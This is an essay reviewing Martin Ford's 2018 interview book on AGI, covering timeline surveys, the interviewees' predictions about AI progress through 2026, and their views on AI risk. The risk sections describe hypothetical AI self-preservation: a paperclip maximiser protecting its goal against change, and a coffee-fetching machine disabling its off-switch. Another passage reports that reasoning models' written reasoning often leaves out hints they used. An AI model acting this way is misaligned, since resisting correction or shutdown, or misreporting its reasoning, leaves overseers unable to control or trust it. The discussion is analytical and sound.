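| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | Median 2040, mean 2081 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | About 2061, pooled |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts; no response rate given | Same as Müller and Bostrom | Medians 2061 (AI) and 2065 (robotics) |
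| Ford, 2018 | 18 of 23 (78%) | Think like a human; no list of tasks | Median 2093, mean 2099 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 of 406 (40%) | 99 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, at a typical human's level, with one system | Median 2068, mean 2124 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%), with 296 used | More than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060, pooled |

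Ford's remark was right about the older surveys but out of date for the newer ones. AI Impacts lists seven surveys from 2009 to 2013 that give a median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI. Six of the medians fall between 2040 and 2050, and the other is 2035. But the list makes the agreement look broader than it was, because it counts the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey as separate surveys. The six medians come from three research projects, and Bostrom co-authored two of them.

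The same page already included the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, with a note that its medians were later than the rest, at 2056 or beyond depending on the question. Walsh's 2017 results were also in the 2060s. When Ford's book went to press, the two most recent large surveys of experts both fell outside his range by at least a decade. The results that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published two months after Ford's book also fell outside it. The dates moved back only later, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put the 50 percent year at 2047, based on a 2023 survey.

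Ford also compared his own figure, which is a mean, with medians. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled their mean up to 2081, 41 years after their median. Ford's mean is only 18 years later than theirs, and it is 25 years earlier than the mean from the group that Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in the same summer.

However, this doesn't remove the difference. Ford's median, 2093, is only six years before his mean, because nobody gave him a date after 2200. It is still 25 years later than the latest median in the table and 53 years later than Müller and Bostrom's.

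### Why Ford's interviewees gave later dates

Some of the gap comes from who answered the older surveys. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI or its impacts, and Walsh objected that such people might be predisposed to expect AGI early. Of the conference attendees invited, 65 percent replied, compared with 29 percent of the 100 most cited AI authors. The attendees' median was 2040, and the most cited authors' was 2050. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI, although the people working on it may also know the most about it.

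A quick poll at a 2018 conference on human-level AI had far more optimistic results than Ford's. According to a press report that Brooks discusses on his blog, 37 percent of respondents expected human-level AI in five to ten years. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reports that another 28 percent said it would take 20 years and only 2 percent said never. Three of Ford's 18, or 17 percent, gave a date within 20 years. The difference suggests that the results of such polls depended heavily on who was asked. Brooks remarked that he saw "more large hats than cattle" on the conference's website, a Texan expression for more talk than results.

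But this explanation is incomplete. Grace, Walsh and Zhang did not recruit at AGI conferences, and the experts they surveyed still gave dates about 30 years earlier than Ford's median.

Ford offered age as an explanation. He told The Verge that there was "probably a rough correlation" between youth and optimism, and that several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's ups and downs. The two public answers don't fit this, since Kurzweil, the more optimistic of the two, was 70 and Brooks was 63. Grace and colleagues also didn't find that seniority predicted people's dates, but their median respondent had been in the field for only six years, so their result is weak evidence about people who had worked on AI since the 1970s. Ford knew everyone's answer and may have seen a real pattern among his 18, but nobody else can check because the poll was anonymous.

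Two surveys give little support to the idea that eminent researchers are more cautious. In 2016 Etzioni sent 193 fellows of the main American AI society a single question about when superintelligence would arrive, and Walsh reports the results. Of the 80 who replied, including Hinton and Brooks, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. Their answers resemble those of Ford's group, but superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, and "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2200. Grace and colleagues found no link between researchers' citations and the dates they predicted, which counts against the idea.

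Kurzweil blamed what he called "engineer's pessimism". Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* explains that he thought his colleagues wrongly expected progress to be linear rather than exponential. Ford agreed that this pessimism played a part but left open which side was right. Such pessimism would fit Walsh's finding that the median date for non-experts was 2039, more than two decades before the experts' median. But experts would also have given later dates if they understood the problems better than the public, so the finding doesn't show whether the pessimism was a mistake.

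Geography fits the numbers better than any of these explanations. Grace and colleagues grouped their respondents by the country where they had been undergraduates. The median predicted wait was 76 years for those who had studied in the United States and 28 years for those who had studied in China. Counted from 2016, the US figure gives 2092, a year before Ford's median. Zhang and colleagues also found shorter timelines among researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia. Most of Ford's interviewees worked in the United States and none worked in China. But many had grown up abroad, and Grace's survey grouped people by where they had studied, not where they worked, so the close match may be partly luck.

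### How the press presented the poll

Axios opened its story with Kurzweil's guess of 2029 and Brooks's guess of 2200, and left out the average. The two dates suited a story about how little the field agreed on, but they were the most extreme of the 18 answers and did not show that 14 people had named 2068 or later.

Vincent's article in The Verge gave the average, called the survey informal, reported that only 18 of the 23 interviewees had answered, and included Russell's objection to naming dates. But the heading above the figures was "Researchers guess by 2099, there's a 50 percent chance we'll have built AGI", which presents an average of individual guesses as a forecast by the whole group. Vincent concluded that AGI was "a comfortable distance away", although four of the 18 had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving within 22 years.

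## What the interviewees thought AI still lacked, and what came of it

When Ford asked what AI still needed to reach AGI, his interviewees kept naming the same problems: understanding language, learning without labels, reasoning, planning far ahead, common sense, and grasping cause and effect. By December 2026, researchers had solved most of these problems, or had made enough progress that few people would still call them separate scientific mysteries. They did it mainly with large neural networks, starting from a technique that Hinton had mentioned to Ford almost in passing.

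### Reading a textbook

Russell thought nobody had a good way of turning ordinary language into knowledge that a machine could reason with. He proposed the clearest test of any interviewee, in which a machine reads a chemistry textbook and then solves real exam problems (p. 51 of the Packt Publishing edition). The problems could not be multiple choice, and the machine would have to show the derivations behind its answers. It should then be able to do the same with a physics or biology textbook.

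Ferrucci recalled that when his daughter was seven, her science book asked how electricity is produced. She noticed that "created" means the same as "produced", found the phrase "by water flowing over turbines", and told her father that she could answer by copying it without knowing what electricity was. Ferrucci said most language AI worked like this, except that his daughter knew she hadn't understood.

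Bengio doubted that text alone would be enough, because a computer that had read a great deal would still struggle to understand words that nobody had connected to real things. He favored "grounded" language learning, in which a program links words to images, videos or objects that it can act on. LeCun put even less weight on language, calling it "sort of an epiphenomenon of intelligence", and pointed out that orangutans have plenty of common sense but no language.

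Etzioni was already giving machines school exams, and he told Ford that his institute's programs earned "something like a D" on full tests. A year later, in *From ‘F’ to ‘A’ on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that their program Aristo had scored more than 90 percent on an eighth-grade science exam, up from the 59.3 percent achieved by the best system in 2016, and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade exam. They left out all questions that had diagrams or needed written answers, so this test was much easier than Russell's. But they had built the new Aristo on recent language models, and its improvement was an early sign of how much those models could do.

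Google came closer to the textbook test in its report on *Gemini 1.5* (2024). It gave the model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences and very little from its explanations. This is a weakness if the aim is to learn from a textbook as a student does.

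Leading models now write out derivations for problems far harder than any in a school chemistry exam, so they can clearly pass the exam half of Russell's test. However, they usually know the chemistry already from thousands of books and web pages. They also didn't need the explicit method for turning sentences into logical structures that Russell thought was missing. Bengio's doubt about text also looks too strong, because GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, learned to translate, summarize and answer questions from text alone. Most leading models since then have also trained on images, so it is hard to tell how much models could have learned from text alone.

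### Learning without labels

LeCun thought the main hurdle was that machines could not learn as babies do. In their first months, babies learn that the world is three-dimensional, that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported things fall, without anyone labeling any of this for them. He called this kind of learning self-supervised. He did not think the reinforcement learning of 2018 could replace it, because a program learning to drive by trial and error would have to go off a cliff 10,000 times before it worked out how not to. LeCun said people learn to drive in about 15 hours because they can already predict what will happen when the car reaches the edge.

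Ford asked Hinton about the problem of labels, and Hinton replied that it was partly a confusion over words. Suppose a network sees "the cat sat on the" and has to predict the next word. The text already contains the label, "mat", so nobody has to add one. Developers score each guess by the probability the network gave the correct word. If it gave "mat" a probability of 25 percent, its error (the negative natural logarithm of 0.25) is 1.39. If it gave 50 percent, the error falls to 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the network moves on to the next word.

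This is how developers train large language models. Hinton makes the remark on page 86 and credits Bengio with applying the idea to real text many years earlier. So the interviewees knew about the most important ingredient of AI's progress over the next eight years, and two of them had helped invent it. Hinton also agreed with Ford that the lack of a general form of unsupervised learning was one of the main obstacles. But neither he nor Bengio suggested to Ford that predicting words on a huge scale might produce a program that could hold a conversation or write software.

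LeCun wanted machines to learn how the world works by watching YouTube, but progress with video has been slower than with text. For *V-JEPA 2*, a project LeCun worked on at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network predicted an abstract summary of the missing parts of a clip, which is easier than predicting every pixel. After also training on 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how robot arms should move to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from. This supports LeCun's idea, but the results are far more limited than what text prediction has achieved in language.

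### Reasoning

Hinton expected reasoning to come late in AI because, he argued, it had come late in evolution, on top of brain systems that had developed for other purposes. He therefore expected neural networks to surpass people at interpreting medical images while they were still much worse at reasoning about them. He said it would be "quite a long time" before they reasoned as well as people.

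Hassabis planned for DeepMind to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning. He was confident in this approach because the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning called temporal difference learning. At each step, the learner adds the reward it has just received to the future reward it now expects, and compares the total with what it had expected before. If the total is higher, it strengthens the behavior that led there. Dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference. Hassabis believed reinforcement learning would be sufficient for general intelligence "once you scale it up enough", although he also thought supervised and unsupervised learning would be needed along the way. His remaining milestones were abstract concepts that carry over to new tasks, better language understanding, and the symbol manipulation of older AI programs done with newer techniques.

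Both ingredients turned out to matter, but in a different order from the one DeepMind's record in games suggested. Developers first trained a network to predict text and then applied reinforcement learning to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a language model mathematics problems and had it write out its working before the final answer. A program rewarded correct final answers, and training made the kinds of working that led to them more likely. The researchers gave this version of the model no worked solutions to copy, yet its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes.

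In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to hard optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks can only fill in gaps between examples they have seen. Hinton was right that fluent language would come before good reasoning, but good reasoning came much sooner than "quite a long time" suggests, at least in mathematics.

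### Planning over long stretches

The other breakthrough Russell thought AI needed was the ability to act over long periods. AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead, but a person typing one paragraph sends tens of millions of commands to the muscles. A robot that looked 30 commands ahead at that level would be planning only a few milliseconds into the future.

People manage because they plan at several levels. Russell's example was "Tomorrow I'm going to get on the plane and fly back to Paris." He would fill in the taxi, the passport and the walk to the gate later, and would never consciously plan each finger movement. Russell said AI researchers could write programs that used such a hierarchy if someone supplied it, but did not understand how a machine could come up with the high-level actions by itself.

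Human writing turned out to contain many of them. Recipes, repair manuals and project plans all break large tasks into smaller ones, and a model that has learned to predict such text can produce a plan for a new task. Developers then let the model carry out the steps with software tools, check the results and change the plan. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and estimated how long the tasks were that a model could complete half the time. For the best model in early 2025, these were tasks that took people about 50 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of 2026. Progress has been at least that fast, since leading models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person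 a day or more.

The results still need checking. The software company Cognition designed its test *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to measure whether a program's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the company's own comparison in November 2026, scored 49.1 percent. The work can also fall short even when the plan is sound at every level. Russell's example about muscles is different, because text contains very little about how to move a finger.

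### Common sense

Etzioni gave two examples of questions that any adult can answer at once but a machine could not: whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, and whether a plant's leaves will grow faster if someone moves it from a dark room to a window. His programs could represent photosynthesis well enough, but they did not connect the window with light. Marcus pointed out that nobody writes on Wikipedia that toasters are smaller than cars, yet we need to know this to see why "Gary got run over by a toaster" is strange.

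An earlier project called Cyc had tried to build common sense by hand. Beginning in about 1984, Doug Lenat and his colleagues wrote down everyday facts and rules in a formal language, but after more than 30 years the project was still struggling. Etzioni's institute had started Project Mosaic, a $125 million effort that would use crowdsourcing and machine learning instead. It would begin with a test of common sense, which Cyc had never had, so that researchers could measure progress. Marcus was more excited about Mosaic than about any other project in AI.

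Bengio was certain that common sense would "emerge as part of the learning process", as he thought it did in people, without anyone having to put the facts in. LeCun hoped for the same. Etzioni told Ford that he saw no data to support such claims but would be very excited if any appeared.

The data appeared fairly soon, some of it on a test from Etzioni's own institute. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) asked programs to choose the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene. People got more than 95 percent right, and the best models got less than 48 percent. In 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95.3 percent for GPT-4, which had no hand-built store of facts like Cyc's. Bengio and LeCun were right about this. The questions Etzioni gave Ford are now easy for AI models, although a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that a model has all the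 common sense of a person.

Marcus had a related worry, which has held up better, that neural networks do well on common cases and badly on rare ones. A Google program had described a parking sign covered with stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. DeepMind's program for the video game Breakout seemed to have learned to trap the ball behind a wall, but it failed if someone moved the paddle up by three pixels. He told Ford that even barricades could confuse a driverless car. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure.

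### Cause and effect

Bengio also named causality as a basic missing ingredient. He said that people who have never been in a car accident can imagine one and work out what to do, because they understand cause and effect. A program that has learned only which things tend to occur together will go wrong when conditions change. He wanted programs to act in virtual worlds and observe the effects.

In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that let a computer update many linked probabilities efficiently. He then spent 30 years on a mathematical language for causes. He told Ford that deep learning was a matter of fitting very complicated functions to a cloud of points, and said he did not mean this as an insult. But Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him saying that deep learning's impressive achievements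 "amount to just curve fitting". He also repeated to Ford that the field had been picking low-hanging fruit.

His argument depends on distinguishing three abilities, which he calls seeing, intervening and imagining. Suppose someone keeps a record for 100 days. On 40 days there is both rain and mud, on 40 there is neither, on 10 there is rain without mud, and on 10 there is mud without rain. It rains on half of all days but on 80 percent of muddy ones. Seeing means noticing this pattern, which lets us predict rain from mud.

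Now suppose someone makes the street muddy with a hose. If rain causes mud, the chance of rain stays at 50 percent, but if mud somehow caused rain, it would rise to 80 percent. Pearl writes the chance of rain on days when we happen to see mud as P(rain | mud), and the chance of rain when we make the mud ourselves as P(rain | do(mud)). The record is the same under both theories, so we could not tell which is true even with 100 million more days of it. Imagining goes further, to what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different, such as how history would have gone if Oswald had not killed Kennedy.

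Pearl (2018) concluded in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that purely statistical systems cannot reason about interventions or look back at what might have been, and "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". Reinforcement learning did not satisfy him either, although it involves acting on the world. He told Ford that a program could learn only about actions someone had already tried, whereas people can think about the effects of banning cigarettes without ever having seen a ban. In a newspaper essay of the same year, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, the mathematics writer who co-wrote *The Book of Why* with him, expected "a mini-revolution in AI" once researchers combined data with causal reasoning, which would let machines plan actions they had never seen.

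Pearl's mathematics is right, but it doesn't support his whole conclusion. Unlike a record of rain and mud, text is full of statements about causes, reports of experiments and arguments over what might have happened. A model can learn that mosquitoes spread malaria the way most people do, by being told, without working it out from statistics. Pearl himself told Ford that parents, peers and culture can give us a causal model, provided that we have the machinery to use it. His proof could not settle whether a network would build such machinery while learning to predict text, which had to be tested by experiment.

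In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. Methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 97 percent accuracy, 13 points above the best earlier programs, which had worked from measurements of the two variables. Much of this must be recall of what people have written. Debugging is better evidence that a model can use causal knowledge, because an AI agent that repairs software has to guess what is causing a failure, change one thing and run the program again. Agents now do this for hours at a time, often on programs that did not exist when developers trained the model.

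Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. So Pearl and Bengio were probably right that general intelligence needs causal knowledge, but it was a mistake to assume that people would have to design a special component for it.

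Pearl's essay in *Possible Minds*, "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines", makes a complaint about deep learning that still applies. Deep learning usually gives the right result, but when it fails, he writes in the line that Brockman's website uses to introduce the essay, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Ferrucci had the same objection and asked Ford whether anyone would hand over decisions to people who could not explain their reasoning. Some models now write out their reasoning, but what they write may not be how they reached the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

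### Neural networks or hybrid systems

Hinton gave the harshest answer to Ford's question about hybrid systems. He compared supporters of symbolic AI to car makers who admit that electric motors work well but propose using one to inject petrol into the engine. He said they wanted deep learning as a "low-level servant" for their symbolic reasoning and had not understood that they were being swept away.

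Hinton also argued that the mind works through large patterns of neural activity. People assume that it uses symbols throughout, he thought, because symbols go in and symbols come out. In the 1980s he had trained a small network on family relationships. It learned, for example, that Charlotte's mother is Victoria and her father is James. A symbolic program could use a rule to infer that Victoria and James are married. Hinton's network produced the right answer without rules, through interactions between the numerical features it had learned for each person.

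Marcus based his case for rules on how children learn. Remembering "sing" and "sang" may help a child learn "ring" and "rang". But people can also say that Diane "rouged" her face, even though the verb resembles nothing they have heard before, and Marcus took this as evidence of a rule for adding "-ed". In a 1999 experiment, he played seven-month-old babies two minutes of made-up sentences such as "la ta ta". He then played them new syllables, and they looked longer when the pattern changed ("wo fe wo") than when it stayed the same ("wo fe fe"). He concluded that people are born ready to learn abstract rules. He wanted AI developers to build in some of this structure, including symbols, causality, and the idea that objects move along continuous paths.

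Others had working hybrids. Tenenbaum and Russell used probabilistic programming, in which a researcher writes a model of some part of the world as a program that includes uncertainty, and the computer reasons backward from evidence to causes. Russell's group had used it to help monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty. Their model described how seismic waves travel and how detectors make mistakes, and it inferred from each day's signals which earthquakes or explosions had taken place. Ferrucci combined neural networks with formal logic and dialogue. Tenenbaum also pointed out that AlphaGo, deep learning's most famous success, was a hybrid, since a neural network suggested moves and a traditional search program explored them.

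Bengio took a position between these camps, though he rejected the word "hybrid". He wanted to solve the old problems of reasoning and planning "using the building blocks coming from deep learning". He accepted that networks need structure, but only of a very general kind. His example was attention, a mechanism that lets a network decide which parts of its input matter most at each moment. It had already improved machine translation. Bengio was right about the importance of attention, which is the central component of the transformer.

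In two mathematics competitions that bear on this argument, translating problems into formal logic proved useful to AI systems but not necessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, with a pair of hybrid systems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The following year a version of its language model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems in ordinary English, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

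Symbolic programs are still in use. OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture together with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step by fixed logical rules. Language models also write and run ordinary computer code for exact calculation. This is a hybrid of a sort, but the neural network uses the symbolic program as a tool, which is the reverse of the arrangement Hinton was mocking.

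Hinton's account of what happens between the question and the answer also needs correcting, because a reasoning model produces strings of symbols in between, sometimes many pages of them, that help it reach the right answer. Each word still comes out of the large patterns of activity he described. Bengio's prediction fits this best, since the network learned to do the work of symbolic AI without a separate symbolic reasoner inside it. Marcus and Tenenbaum can fairly reply that the most reliable systems still use outside tools with exact rules.

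### What bigger machines did

Russell told Ford that the missing breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Many of the interviewees shared this view, and it was one of their biggest mistakes.

GPT-3 provided early evidence against it. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models that differed mainly in size. The model with 13 billion weights added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time. The largest, with 175 billion, was right nearly every time, although nobody had added a module for arithmetic. Larger models were also better at learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

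Russell's view of scale was also a reason he gave for avoiding dates. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that one effect of scale was predictable. The error in guessing the next word fell in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights, as long as data and computing power did not run short. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the error by about 16 percent. The formula gave companies a reason to spend money on larger models, but it did not predict which abilities those models would have, so Russell's caution about dates is still partly justified.

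The history in Ford's book should perhaps have made people more careful, since more computing power had already helped turn one apparent failure into a success. Backpropagation dates from the 1980s and disappointed nearly everyone for decades. Hinton recalls that in the 1990s most experts thought it was hopeless to learn many layers of features from data alone. Brooks, who was not an enthusiast, told Ford that the method finally worked because of a few extra techniques, more layers and "a lot more computation".

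In Russell's defense, size alone would not have produced the systems of 2026. GPT-3 was large, but it often continued a question with more questions when the user wanted an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues corrected this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used the rankings as a reward. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was another new method, as was giving models tools and time to search for a solution.

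But these methods work best on a model that has already learned a great deal from a very large amount of text, and reinforcement learning itself takes a lot of computing power. Scale seems to have done much of what Russell expected new ideas to do, and to have made the new ideas that did arrive much more useful. Hassabis came closer than Russell. He expected technical problems but was willing to bet that a method known to work on a small scale would eventually work on a large one.

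### Hands, and learning from very little

Brooks thought people underestimated how hard it is to use a hand. He told Ford that a person holding a cheap plastic grabber, the kind used to reach a light bulb, could do things that no robot could do in 2018. A better mechanical hand would therefore not be enough. Robots also needed better skin, sensors and control, all at the same time. Brooks had recently put together some IKEA furniture and reckoned it took about 200 different movements. He said his own company's robots might manage a rough demonstration of one of them after months of work.

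Robots have improved since then. Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they hadn't been trained in, although they didn't always succeed. This is more general than the single-task demonstrations Brooks complained about, but still far behind what AI can do with text. One likely reason is that AI can learn from the enormous amount of writing on the internet, but hardly anyone has recorded physical data such as the forces on a person's fingertips as they tighten a screw.

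The other large gap is in how much data a machine needs to learn something. Tenenbaum had built his career on the question of how people "get so much from so little". A child who sees one giraffe knows what a giraffe looks like. Etzioni said that an AI able to learn from a single example would be a real step toward AGI. By one measure this has happened, because a language model shown one example of a new kind of task will often do the next one correctly. LeCun had explained to Ford why this is less impressive than it seems. A network can learn to recognize cats from a few pictures, but only after it has trained on millions of images.

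Tenenbaum told Ford that human children were the only system known to start with little knowledge and reliably grow into adult intelligence. Developers have since reached many of the same abilities another way, by training models on far more text than a child meets. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), who ran a contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimated that a 13-year-old has met at most about 100 million words. GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times as many, and later models on far more still. Nobody has yet built a model that learns as much as a child does from so few words.

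## What the interviewees said about the dangers of AI

Ford ranked the dangers of AI in his introduction. He put hacking and biased algorithms first, as problems that already existed, followed by autonomous weapons. He put the alignment problem last, which he thought was much more speculative, and connected it with what he called Elon Musk's seemingly over-the-top statements.

Ford also brought up Musk when asking Bengio, Li, Hassabis and Rana el Kaliouby about existential risk. He asked Li whether Musk had gone over the top in calling AI a bigger threat than North Korea. That question is hard to answer without judging Musk as well as the danger. Li avoided judging either, and said it wasn't important whether she judged a particular sentence.

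### Who was worried

The table shows how the first ten people in the book answered Ford's questions about losing control of a very capable machine. Neither Ford nor the interviewees chose the labels. "Concerned" means the person thought the danger was real enough to need serious work now. "Open but unworried" means they acknowledged the danger but expected other things to matter more, and "dismissive" means they called it unrealistic or a distraction. Page numbers are from the Packt Publishing edition.

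| Interviewee | Label | Main answer | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Bostrom | Concerned | A capable machine may pursue a goal that nobody intended | 98–102 |
| Stuart Russell | Concerned | People could lose control of their future to machines | 62–68 |
| Demis Hassabis | Concerned | The control problem needs much more research, but people can solve it | 177–179 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Open but unworried | Nuclear war and engineered viruses are bigger threats | 89 |
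| Ray Kurzweil | Open but unworried | People will merge with AI, so conflict between people matters more | 242–249 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Dismissive | The scenarios don't fit the way researchers build AI | 33 |
| Rana el Kaliouby | Dismissive | People design the machines and can switch them off | 221 |
| Yann LeCun | Dismissive | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and machines can learn values | 135–139 |
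| Andrew Ng | Dismissive | The problem is too distant to work on usefully | 202 |
| Fei-Fei Li | Not clear | It is healthy that some people think about it | 155 |

That makes three concerned, two open but unworried, four dismissive and one unclear. Hassabis and Bengio were the hardest to place. Hassabis put himself "in the middle" and was very confident that people could manage the risks, but he also said we should worry about them. (Russell called himself an optimist too.) Bengio thought it was fine for some people to study the question, and acknowledged that things might be different in a few decades. If Hassabis and Bengio both belong in the middle group, the totals would be two concerned, four open but unworried, three dismissive and one unclear.

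These ten are not typical of all 23. They include Bostrom, whom Ford invited because of this subject, and six of the seven people Ford placed at the forefront of deep learning. Of those six, only Hassabis counts as concerned, and he was the only one running a company whose purpose was to build AGI. *Book review architects of intelligence by Martin Ford 2018*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about AI safety, singles out the same people at the two extremes. It describes Ng and LeCun as historically among the loudest skeptics about existential risk, and credits Bostrom and Russell with a major role in establishing AI safety as a field.

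### Goals that nobody intended

People can misuse any technology. Bostrom told Ford that very advanced AI adds the possibility that the technology "could misuse itself". His well-known example starts with an AI that runs a paperclip factory. At first the AI isn't very clever, and the owner keeps improving it because each improvement makes the factory more productive. Eventually it is clever enough to work out that it could make far more paperclips if people were not in control. It then turns the planet into paperclips, or into space probes that go out and make more of them.

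The machine in this story is just extremely good at pursuing its goal. It never hates anyone or rebels. Bostrom called the example a cartoon, but said almost any other goal would have the same result if a powerful enough machine pursued it to the limit, unless the designers had specified the goal very carefully.

Ford asked why a superintelligence wouldn't change its goals, since people do so all the time, and said he never heard anyone discuss this objection. Bostrom replied that the machine would use its present goals to decide whether to change them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to refuse the change and even to develop ways of protecting its goal. He made an exception for machines at roughly the human level, which might alter themselves clumsily and scramble their goals by accident.

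Ford also asked whose values the machine should follow, since people around the world have different ones. Bostrom agreed that this was a real problem but thought engineers first had to be able to make a machine do what its developers want. Otherwise, he thought, nobody would get the chance to argue about which values it should have.

Russell's version of the argument needs fewer assumptions. Intelligence gives people their power over the world, so something more intelligent would have more power than people do. He had made this argument in a 2014 article with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who both later wrote for *Possible Minds*. The article was presented as a review of the film *Transcendence*.

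### Why others were not worried

Russell told Ford that he had collected 25 to 30 arguments for ignoring the problem and that none of them made sense. His example was that people can always turn the machine off, which he compared to saying that AlphaZero is easy to beat at Go because you only have to put the white pieces in the right places. El Kaliouby used the argument about turning the machine off.

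He then explained what could go wrong. Suppose someone gives a very capable machine the single goal of fetching the coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, or to stop anyone who reaches for it. No instinct for survival is necessary. (Russell hoped to avoid this by building machines that are uncertain about what people want.)

The coffee example also counters LeCun's argument that the desire to take over the world is linked to testosterone rather than intelligence. Ford pointed out to him that Bostrom's paperclip-making machine has no such desire either. LeCun replied that it was unrealistic to think people clever enough to build AGI would start by telling it to make as many paperclips as possible.

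LeCun then made a better argument, that designers don't have to write down a machine's values in advance and get them right the first time. People learn most of their values, parents teach children right from wrong, and engineers could train machines in a similar way. He compared the worriers to people who fear that nobody will be able to invent brakes and safety belts, before anyone has invented the engine. He thought the engine was much harder to invent.

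But five pages earlier, LeCun himself had said that one of the problems that might appear on the way to AGI was how to give machines motivations that make them "behave properly around humans". So he and Bostrom agreed that the problem needed solving, but disagreed about how hard it would be. LeCun's comparison with children doesn't settle how hard it is, because children start out with a lot in common with the adults who teach them, and a machine may not.

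Ng compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He hoped that people would live there in a century and that someone would help if children were then dying of pollution, but nobody had landed on the planet yet, so he found it difficult to work productively on the problem. Bostrom, however, said that researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his own institute were already working on alignment, and that it had become possible to publish technical papers about it. Hassabis said that some of the long-term problems were so hard that people should work on them before they needed the answers. Ng would be right if nobody could learn anything useful until AGI existed, but DeepMind was already building tools to examine how its current programs worked.

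Ng and LeCun also rejected a "fast takeoff", in which a machine improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent almost at once. LeCun said that believers in it ignored the friction that slows every real process, such as running out of resources. He may well have been right, but a machine that became very capable over 20 years could still have the wrong goal, and Bostrom had opened his own interview by telling Ford that self-improvement was only one scenario among several. LeCun thought people could build a specialized AI to destroy a dangerous general one, much as very simple viruses can kill people. He did not explain how they would have the specialized AI ready in time or keep it under control.

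Bengio called the scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" because they didn't fit how researchers built AI in 2018, and because they drew attention away from killer robots, political advertising and discrimination, which governments could already do something about. Bostrom described AI safety as still a very small field, so it can't have taken many researchers from other work, though it may have taken more of the public's attention, thanks to Musk. Calling a risk "science fiction" also doesn't settle whether it is real. Russell complained that people used the same words about autonomous weapons, which Bengio was campaigning against.

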